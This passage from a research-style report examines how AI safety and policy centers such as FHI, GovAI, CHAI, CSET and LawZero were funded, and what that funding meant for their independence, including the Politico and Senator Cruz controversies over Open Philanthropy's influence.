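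Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, could not save the institute. FHI asked it to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. Promising another grant would have done little to help, because Oxford had stopped FHI from raising money and a large part of the last grant was still unspent.

### Two other Oxford institutes

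FHI's largest team left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up a program on AI governance, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in 2018. GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021. The immediate cause was that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his position there. Sandberg says GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions, and the people involved had already considered forming a nonprofit to reduce administrative work. Most of GovAI's members were also based outside Oxford.

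GovAI moved into the same building as FHI. Leaving let it start recruiting as soon as it relaunched, when it advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows. FHI still needed the faculty's permission to hire anyone.

GovAI was not fully independent at first, however, because it relied on a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a group without its own. According to an undated page on GovAI's website, the sponsor, Effective Ventures, had final authority over GovAI. GovAI's advisory board, whose first members included Dafoe and Helen Toner of CSET, could only make recommendations until GovAI was registered as a charity and the board took over.

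After leaving Oxford, GovAI also had to set its own rules on conflicts of interest. Dafoe remained its president while he led a strategy and governance team at DeepMind, one of the companies whose regulation GovAI studied. GovAI said it would not take money from private companies and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from decisions. Oxford had been stricter, refusing to let Dafoe hold both jobs, and lost the whole center as a result.

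The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stayed at Oxford. It opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. Its subjects overlapped with FHI's, but it was a much more conventional academic institute. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals, and young economists from its training program went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Ough cites GPI as proof that an organization comparable to FHI could survive the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy.

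The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. GPI gives no reason on its closing page. Its director had earlier resigned for personal reasons and said that funding was less plentiful than before, but also that Open Philanthropy was not its only donor. Open Philanthropy, GPI's largest known supporter, had recommended two grants totaling £2.4 million for its operating costs, one of several signs that it had not simply abandoned the institute. There isn't enough evidence to blame GPI's closure on a conflict with its host university, as there is for FHI's. But the closure does show that publishing in the right journals is not enough to make a university center permanent.

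### Buying services outside the university

Open Philanthropy sent some of GPI's £2.4 million through the charity that had sponsored GovAI instead of paying it all to Oxford. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) offers a similar arrangement as a regular service, so that research groups can stay in their universities and avoid some university rules.

CHAI researcher Andrew Critch founded BERI as a public charity in 2017. Donors give money to BERI instead of to the university, and BERI hires programmers, organizes conferences or buys computers for a research group free of charge. The university still employs the professors and enrolls the students, and the group still uses the university's name.

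CHAI was one of BERI's main clients from the start. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, after BERI had already helped with its website and events. The donor's reason was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. Later grants paid for larger things:

| What BERI provided for CHAI | Open Philanthropy's grant |
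|---|---|
| Contractors, part-time staff and some of BERI's own core staff | $403,890 |
| Machine learning engineers | $250,000 |
| A computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it | $1,126,160 |
| Stipends, software and computing for interns, over two years | $500,000 |

These four grants total about $2.3 million, roughly two-fifths of CHAI's founding grant. Open Philanthropy decided to pay for the engineers after professors and students said CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Doctoral students can't easily provide that support because they need to publish their own research.

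The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has expanded its support well beyond CHAI. It set up a program that gives selected university groups services they would find "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", as Open Philanthropy put it when it gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake. BERI says it has supported more than 105 research groups and projects. That number shows a lot of demand, but a group that got help with one event counts the same as CHAI.

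Donors still pay for administration under this arrangement, since part of the first CHAI grant went to BERI's core staff. BERI also gets much of its money from the donors who fund its clients. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Using BERI therefore makes a center less dependent on its university's administrators but does not necessarily widen its range of donors.

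BERI also can't appoint a professor, admit a doctoral student or overrule a dean. Its help works best when the university is slow but friendly, as Berkeley seems to have been with CHAI. The faculty controlled most of the research contracts at FHI, so an outside charity could have sped up purchases and conference arrangements there but could not have made the faculty renew those contracts.

### LawZero

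In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, launched LawZero, a freestanding nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI systems that are safe by design. The project started inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. In a press interview he said he wanted the systems to be honest.

LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, would make predictions about the world but have no goals and take no actions of its own. One intended use is to supervise AI agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In CHAI's assistance games, a machine acts for a person but is uncertain about the person's goals, whereas LawZero wants a machine with no goals of its own. LawZero published a mathematical framework for this idea in July 2026 and announced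 it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, among its donors. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which works out to about $20 million a year. That is nearly twice the yearly average of CSET's founding grant, though LawZero started with fewer people than CSET planned to have in its first summer. LawZero evidently expected to grow quickly and spend heavily on computing.

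LawZero also had to start fundraising again almost immediately. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought its total to more than $35 million, according to LawZero. The Canadian government then promised support without naming an amount, The Logic reported. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, roughly six times what LawZero had raised before. At $20 million a year, the earlier money would have run out around March 2027, perhaps six months after the commitment.

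*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing in Canada with two Canadian data center companies. LawZero (2026) qualifies the amount with "up to", so the final amount may be smaller.

Two governments are now likely to provide most of LawZero's money, although LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help build AI "on Canadian terms". That aim differs somewhat from making AI safe for everyone, though the two may never conflict, since a safety system built in Canada could protect people anywhere. But if the Canadian government wants a product that Canadian companies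 can sell and Bengio wants to delay it for more testing, LawZero's nonprofit status would not replace any funding the government withdrew.

The nonprofit has a board that could support Bengio. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named six directors, including Bengio himself, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The directors' published biographies mention no job at any of the launch donors named above. Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, is also a director, so LawZero has kept a formal tie to the academic institute where it began.

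### What each form offers

| Center | Legal form | Who has final authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Part of Oxford | The university | Closed in April 2024 |
| GPI | Part of Oxford | The university | Closed in July 2025 |
| GovAI | Part of Oxford, then a nonprofit | A sponsoring charity, with its own board due to take over | Left Oxford in 2021 |
| CHAI | Part of Berkeley, with services from BERI | The university | Still at Berkeley |
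| CSET | Part of Georgetown | The university | Still at Georgetown |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | Its own board | Expanding in 2026 |

The table is only weak evidence in favor of freestanding institutes, because both university closures were at the same university and LawZero is only a year and a half old. Freestanding institutes also close, as the Overseas Development Council did in 2000 after the Ford Foundation stopped supporting it. FHI closed for almost the opposite reason. It had a willing donor and a large grant but was unable to spend the money.

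A freestanding institute can usually hire faster than a university center, as GovAI did after it left Oxford. It can also set its own salaries, which matters when AI companies want to hire the same people. A university center can avoid some of the university's limits on hiring and pay by going through a charity such as BERI, but only for staff who don't need a university post.

Control of a center depends on who appoints its leader. LawZero's directors presumably have the power to replace Bengio, though using it would be hard because his reputation brings in the money. Georgetown's dean could promote Murdick and then Toner without asking a board of outsiders. At Oxford, the people with authority over FHI worked in a discipline whose members did not especially value FHI's work. CHAI and CSET had better suited hosts, since Berkeley already employed Russell as a computer scientist and Georgetown's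 School of Foreign Service trains people for policy jobs. A donor choosing a host should probably give more weight to this fit than to the university's fame.

Neither university centers nor freestanding institutes are protected from depending on one donor. CSET relies heavily on Open Philanthropy although it is part of a university, while LawZero had several donors at its launch and may soon depend mainly on two governments. If the money stopped, CHAI's professors would keep their jobs because they hold permanent university posts, but most of CSET's staff would lose theirs, and LawZero's researchers would be out of work unless they had posts elsewhere.

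Starting outside a university is also easier than leaving one. FHI's senior staff discussed becoming independent, joining one of Oxford's colleges or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued the connection with Oxford and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Even then, FHI might have had to leave much of its money behind, because gifts normally stay with the university.

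## The dispute over independence, 2023 to 2026

Few people outside the field had much reason to care who funded CSET until Congress began working on AI legislation in 2023. That October, Politico published an investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. A senator and several other news outlets took up the subject, and reporters were still publishing new documents about it in 2026.

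### The charge

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had recently unveiled plans for licensing AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

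The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in policy jobs for a year or two. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had been on the team that launched CSET.

The charge is stronger if it includes the think tanks. Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly all of CSET's money in its early years and had given RAND millions of dollars to spend at Matheny's discretion. A Senate aide with a question about AI could ask the fellow down the hall, read a CSET report and call a RAND researcher, and get three apparently separate opinions, all possibly paid for by the same donor.

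The donor also had ties to two leading AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Coacci 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*), and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021 (Fortune 2025). Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

Some critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing system because only some companies, including those in its own network, would be able to comply with it. She said licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated her accusation.

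Raji may well be right about the effect, since large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and safety tests that a license might require. But that effect is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's motive. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe would probably want the government to license it whether or not they had friends at Anthropic. A donor trying to protect big companies through regulation would also be unlikely to worry, as Open Philanthropy did in 2019, that heavy regulation might come too early.

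Open Philanthropy spent less than the technology industry. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk at more than $330 million. That is about $41 million a year since 2015, and much of it went to technical research. But a fellow in a senator's office looks like any other member of the staff, while the senator knows that a Google lobbyist works for Google.

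Matsakis also found that the network was growing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had just begun publishing research with money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. The Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had registered its first federal lobbyist. But some new groups with similar concerns had other funders, and the co-founder of one said he was paying for it himself.

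### The replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the organization was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said Horizon's founders had at first run the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. This implies that Open Philanthropy paid the first fellows directly, so Politico's description fits the program's first year better than its later ones.

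Zwetsloot gave a fuller reply in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The idea for Horizon came from hiring at CSET in 2019, when he met many people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and he knew of few programs that could train them. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class but was "really hands-off", he said. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

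Host offices also have a say, because a placement requires both sides to agree. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and with the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is decent evidence that Horizon does not require fellows to share its first donor's views.

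Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder. The Examiner gives two examples from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One fellow supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Nobody has shown that either fellow would have taken a different view without Horizon, but both might have needed its help to get their jobs.

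Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy was meant to be only one of several funders. But in 2023 Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists the next year's largest grants as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, making grants in their own names on donors' recommendations. The filings therefore don't identify the original donors, so outsiders can't tell how far Horizon has moved away from its founding donor.

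### Senator Cruz's letters

On July 1, 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about the people carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz noted that the order required more than 100 actions. He asked who had done the work, because the White House said agencies had finished everything due in the first 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs.

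Cruz suspected that outside groups had supplied staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to the government while still paying them. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the federal personnel office. He asked the Commerce Department for the name, title and duties of everyone working there under the act or a similar program, with a copy of each agreement. The request was reasonable because the public can't judge whether an official has a conflict of interest without knowing who sent them.

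Cruz's accusations went further than his evidence. He wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded that large AI technology companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside", but didn't explain how Moskovitz, a philanthropist, was connected to them. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, also attributes the funding to large technology companies. Cruz's sources for the criticism of the fellows and for Moskovitz's role were Politico's investigation and a New York Post article, so his letter does not independently confirm either.

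Cruz and Raji both thought that regulation could protect the largest AI companies, but they were on different sides of the wider argument. Cruz thought Biden's order imposed too many rules, while many of the critics Politico quoted feared that Open Philanthropy would leave technology companies underregulated.

*Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (Benton Institute, 2024) reports that in September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the order. RAND had apparently played some part, since the Examiner quotes Matheny as telling colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. RAND routinely advises the government, so this would be improper only if a donor had shaped the advice.

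Cruz also wrote to the attorney general about GovAI, which had left Oxford in 2021. He wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups trying to influence American AI policy should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). GovAI had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and, he said, lobbied federal officials.

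### Buchanan's move to the White House

According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which draws on government documents, Matheny used the 1970 act to bring Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, into the White House, where he helped write AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

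The article connects this to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the Biden administration. Buchanan then helped restrict chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such restrictions.

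The reimbursement weakens this story considerably, because it means taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay while he worked for the president. Cruz had described officials living on a billionaire's money, which these documents don't show. But Buchanan did have a job to return to at Georgetown, in a center that depended on Open Philanthropy.

The dates don't fit well either. CSET argued in 2020 for controls on chipmaking equipment, before Anthropic had raised any money, so Moskovitz's investment can't have been the reason. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the October 2022 controls, so it isn't evidence that the company caused them, even though they help it.

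Buchanan told the Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, had followed all the legal and ethics rules, and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that a donor gave him instructions, but it doesn't address how he was chosen. Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny partly because they shared concerns, and Matheny had recruited Buchanan first to CSET and then to the White House. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that a tie to CSET does not prove that anyone dictated an official's views.

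### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to charity in 2025, when they were worth about $500 million. The Examiner says he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Coacci describes the new owner as a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Moskovitz and Tuna had a fortune of roughly $20 billion, including the money in their foundation, so the shares were about 2.5 percent of it.

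Because of the transfer, Moskovitz no longer gets richer when Anthropic does well. But if the vehicle keeps the shares, the money available for charity will still rise and fall with the company. That conflict is milder because nobody can spend the gains on themselves. Still, a grantmaker may want a larger budget almost as much as an investor wants a profit.

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give a much larger sum. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, their pledges would come to nearly $38 billion. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which gives it a conflict of interest too.

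Coefficient is likely to distribute some of this money. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the interviewer calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and asks about the impression that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and pointed out that it also has much in common with OpenAI's foundation. He may be right about 2026, but that could change if Anthropic's employees come to supply a large share of Coefficient's budget. Some of the organizations Coefficient supports would then be judging the company that made their donors rich.

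Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is poor evidence of that, because a grantmaker may turn down a campaign to halt AI development for many reasons. METR, the evaluation group that works with RAND, has a stricter funding rule than most groups and takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. CSET has no comparable ban, and its smaller donors include several technology companies.

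### The paper that angered Sam Altman

CSET published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023, the same month as Politico's investigation. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was then on CSET's senior staff and on OpenAI's board.

The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that would be damaging to someone who didn't mean them. When an AI company says that it cares about safety, outsiders learn little, because any company can say so. They learn more if it gives up something valuable, such as the chance to release a product first. The paper contrasts OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. It presents Anthropic's delay as a sign that the company wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged.

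Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was furious that Toner, one of the company's directors, had helped write the paper. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so this is Toner's account. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Altman. Most of the staff protested, and he soon returned, while Toner left the board.

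The paper was one source of tension between Altman and the board, according to Axios (2023), which interviewed CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, about the center's unexpected role. Toner said the directors had concluded after years of experience that they couldn't believe what Altman told them. When she stepped down, she denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023).

CSET needed Toner to write what she thought the evidence showed, while OpenAI could expect her, as a director, to raise criticism inside the company first, since outsiders would give it extra weight coming from her. She had also worked for Open Philanthropy, which had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who distrusted her could therefore explain away any conclusion, dismissing praise of OpenAI as a defense of her own company, or the praise she did give Anthropic as a favor to a company with ties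 to her former employer.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Open Philanthropy was involved in the paper. Readers can also check much of the comparison, because the companies' release dates are public. If anything, the episode is evidence for CSET's independence, since CSET published criticism of a company that its largest donor had supported and one of its leaders helped govern. By the paper's reasoning, that was a fairly costly signal. But CSET could have avoided much of the trouble by leaving the comparison to Toner's co-authors.

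### Orders, self-censorship and selection

Much of the dispute conflates three ways a donor can affect research. The donor can tell researchers what to find, researchers can censor themselves because they want the next grant, or the donor can select people who already share its views.

A study of nuclear weapons policy found all three. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* summarizes Egeland and Pelopidas's December 2022 article, which examined 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign affairs and national security think tanks. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison. Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed think tank analysts and managers who make the grants.

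Funders rarely gave orders. One analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) gives another example from the study, in which a government abruptly withdrew its support from a think tank that had been criticizing nuclear deterrence and bankrupted it. The former employee who described this was sure the motive was political.

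Self-censorship was much more common, and most of the analysts admitted to it. Several feared that bold proposals, particularly for disarmament, would scare off funders. A grant manager confirmed that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal".

Egeland and Pelopidas considered selection the most important of the three. A funder may have no say over a particular report but can still decide which institutes grow and which subjects they study. One interviewee said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse".

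The study can't show how much the money changed the think tanks' work, because every think tank in the sample took it and there was no group without such funding for comparison. Most did not disclose exact amounts, and for some the money was a small part of the budget. The interviews are better evidence that self-censorship exists than of how often it alters a conclusion. Egeland and Pelopidas also say they value the work of many of these think tanks and that close relations with a government can sometimes help an analyst.

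Unlike a weapons manufacturer, Open Philanthropy has nothing to sell. One grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapons told Egeland and Pelopidas that its grants were meant to improve the company's brand, and that the research was of little interest. Open Philanthropy seems to have cared a great deal about the research. That makes it less likely to give grantees orders, but it may select them more strongly for their views, because a donor with firm views on a subject will look harder for people who share them.

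The evidence about AI centers is very uneven. None of the investigations described here, including one based on government documents, produced an example of Open Philanthropy telling CSET, RAND or Horizon what to conclude. Selection is easy to document because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for choosing Russell and Matheny. Berger told Smith that experts at organizations that depend on philanthropy are the kind of people regulators could later hire, which is roughly what Politico had accused Open Philanthropy of wanting. The extent of self-censorship remains unknown. Nobody appears to have interviewed CSET's analysts about it the way Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed the analysts in their study.

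Coefficient has acknowledged the selection problem, at least in general terms. Transformer quotes an October 2025 post in which Coefficient admitted that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Another donor could help if it had different views, but one that relied on Coefficient's advice would add money without adding much disagreement.

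### What CSET's rules can prevent

Under its written funding policy, CSET accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. A director can cite this policy if a donor asks for a different conclusion. The policy doesn't specify what CSET would do next, such as return the money or tell the public. Georgetown provides stronger protection against orders from donors because it employs the researchers.

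The policy also covers personal conflicts of interest. Employees must tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register, which it reviews twice a year and whenever a new project begins. It may then add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. These rules are well suited to a case like Toner's seat on OpenAI's board.

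Conflict-of-interest rules do little about self-censorship. Taking one person off a project works when that person has an unusual interest in the result, but everyone at CSET had an interest in keeping Open Philanthropy happy. Applying the same rule to that conflict would have left nobody to write about the donor's favorite subjects. Long grants help more, because a researcher whose salary is safe for four years has less to fear from an unwelcome paper, though the fear is likely to return as the grant runs out.

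The policy also cannot prevent selection, which happened before the policy existed. CSET even encourages a mild form of selection in the policy by welcoming donors who "share our interest in security and emerging technology". There is little wrong with that, since a donor with no interest in the subject would have no reason to give. But CSET can follow all its rules and still reflect the concerns of the donor who chose its first director.

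CSET publishes its donors' names, so readers can take them into account. But the donor list only places Open Philanthropy in the top category, $10 million or more, and does not show that Open Philanthropy had already given nearly ten times that amount by the end of 2021.

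## Renewal grants, endowment and the end of founding money, 2019 to 2026

Open Philanthropy promised CSET about $105 million and CHAI about $17.7 million, nearly all for fixed terms. The last of the published terms ended around January 2026.

| Date | Center | Amount | Term and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Five years, to open the center |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Five years, to open the center |
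| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | Two years, for research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | Three years, general support |
| After August 2021 | CSET | $3,330,000 | Three years, for a biosecurity project |

### What CHAI received

The 2019 grant to CHAI, recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, was a small supplement. The renewal came in January 2021, seven months before the founding grant was due to end. According to Good Ventures, the larger sum and five-year commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. CHAI's average annual funding from Open Philanthropy rose from $1.1 million to $2.4 million, about a third of the $7 million a year Russell once had in mind.

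EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, about $600,000 less than the three grants in the table, probably because Open Philanthropy changed the size of the 2021 grant in April 2024. CHAI had also received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had therefore given about 95 percent of the money from these three sources, and the other two funders had much the same concerns.

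Neither CHAI nor Coefficient Giving appears to have announced a successor to the 2021 grant. CHAI was still active in June 2026, when it invited about 250 people to a four-day retreat, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), compared with 30 participants at its first workshop. That suggests CHAI had money, but it could have been left over from the 2021 grant, since universities often let a center spend the rest of a grant after its official end date.

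The grantmaker also supported people around CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*, which copies the grantmaker's records, lists a $775,000 grant to Anca Dragan's own laboratory at Berkeley in February 2025. Longterm Wiki also lists a 2019 grant of $705,000 to BERI, a charity that buys services for university groups, for its work with CHAI. A later grant to BERI for CHAI's interns was $1.05 million, though this may be the $500,000 intern grant after an increase. A donor can use such grants to keep paying for students and engineers without renewing its support for the center.

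### How CSET reached $100 million

In 2021, CSET announced $42 million in new support from Open Philanthropy, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. But Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the August 2021 grant as $38.92 million. The rest was almost certainly a $3.33 million grant from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program to study biological research that could be used for harm as well as good, which would bring the total to $42.25 million.

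The total also has to include the $8 million that Open Philanthropy gave in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge:

55 + 8 + 38.92 + 3.33 = 105.25

Without the $8 million, the total is a little over $97 million, which is probably how the Washington Examiner got its lower figure. The Hoya's *CSET receives $42 million grant* calls the new money CSET's third round of funding, which fits this count. The $105 million averages about $15 million a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, well above the founding grant's average of $11 million a year.

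### CSET's donors in 2025

In its annual report for 2025, CSET thanked 13 donors for gifts made that year:

| Size of gift | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Eric Schmidt, NobleReach Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, Nvidia, Richard Danzig |

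Open Philanthropy is missing. Danzig, whose warning about military technology had helped persuade it to fund CSET, was now giving a small amount of his own money.

The minimums of the bands add up to only about $2.4 million. The 11 donors below the top band gave at most about $4.4 million together, so Falls and Google.org would have had to give at least $10.6 million between them for the year's gifts to reach $15 million. That is possible but unlikely, because CSET lists each of them as having given between $1 million and $10 million over the years.

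CSET may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's money in 2025, even though the funder isn't on the list. The list covers gifts made that year, and a center can spend a 2021 grant for years. The Hoya reported in 2021 that the new money would sustain CSET through 2025, although the August grant was officially for three years. CSET could also still afford to fund others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it as one of five principal supporters in 2025 of FAR.AI, the safety research group that Adam Gleave joined after CHAI. That support may have come from money reserved for outside research, so it doesn't prove that CSET could cover its own salaries for long.

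Coefficient Giving appears to have made no new grant to CSET as of December 2026, though it still had money for large grants. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, nearly as much as CSET's August 2021 grant. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026 for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Coefficient has not given a reason for the lack of a new grant to CSET. It may have decided that CSET could now find its own donors or that other groups needed the money more, or it may have been waiting for CSET to spend what it had.

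### Companies in place of a philanthropist

CSET sells memberships in a program called CSET Forum, which it says will provide resources it needs to continue its work. The program is for companies, foundations and individuals with an interest in security and technology. Members get early access to reports and can meet researchers at roundtables. Higher levels add private briefings and dinners with the center's leaders. CSET discloses the fees only on request.

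A chip company that gets a report early can prepare its response before officials or competitors have read it. The advantage is modest, but it is odd for a center that advises the government to sell it. CSET could reduce the problem by giving members reports only a few hours early, or by not giving them early access to reports about their own industry.

Most of the gifts are too small to matter much. Nvidia, which makes the chips at the center of the dispute over export controls, gave less than $15,000 in 2025, under a thousandth of what CSET had been receiving each year from Open Philanthropy. Google.org is a more serious case because it was one of CSET's two largest donors that year and is the charitable arm of a company that builds some of the most advanced AI models and designs its own AI chips.

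No company on the 2025 list had as much power over CSET as Open Philanthropy once did. But Google and Nvidia, unlike Open Philanthropy, can gain or lose billions of dollars from rules that CSET helps officials write. Having several corporate donors protects a center only when their interests differ. Google and Nvidia, for example, might disagree about chip exports but agree that the government should not license AI models.

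A few small corporate gifts probably make CSET slightly less dependent on its founding donor without doing much harm to its credibility, but they can't replace that donor. If every company gave just under $100,000, the top of Apple's donation band, CSET would need about 150 companies to raise $15 million a year. It will have to shrink, find another very large donor, or return to its founding donor.

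CSET's list of past donors shows how hard the second option is. The Rockefeller and Sloan foundations, which once built whole fields, have each given it between $200,000 and $499,999. The Musk Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation have each given between $1 million and $10 million. Each of the four has given less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave.

### What an endowment would cost

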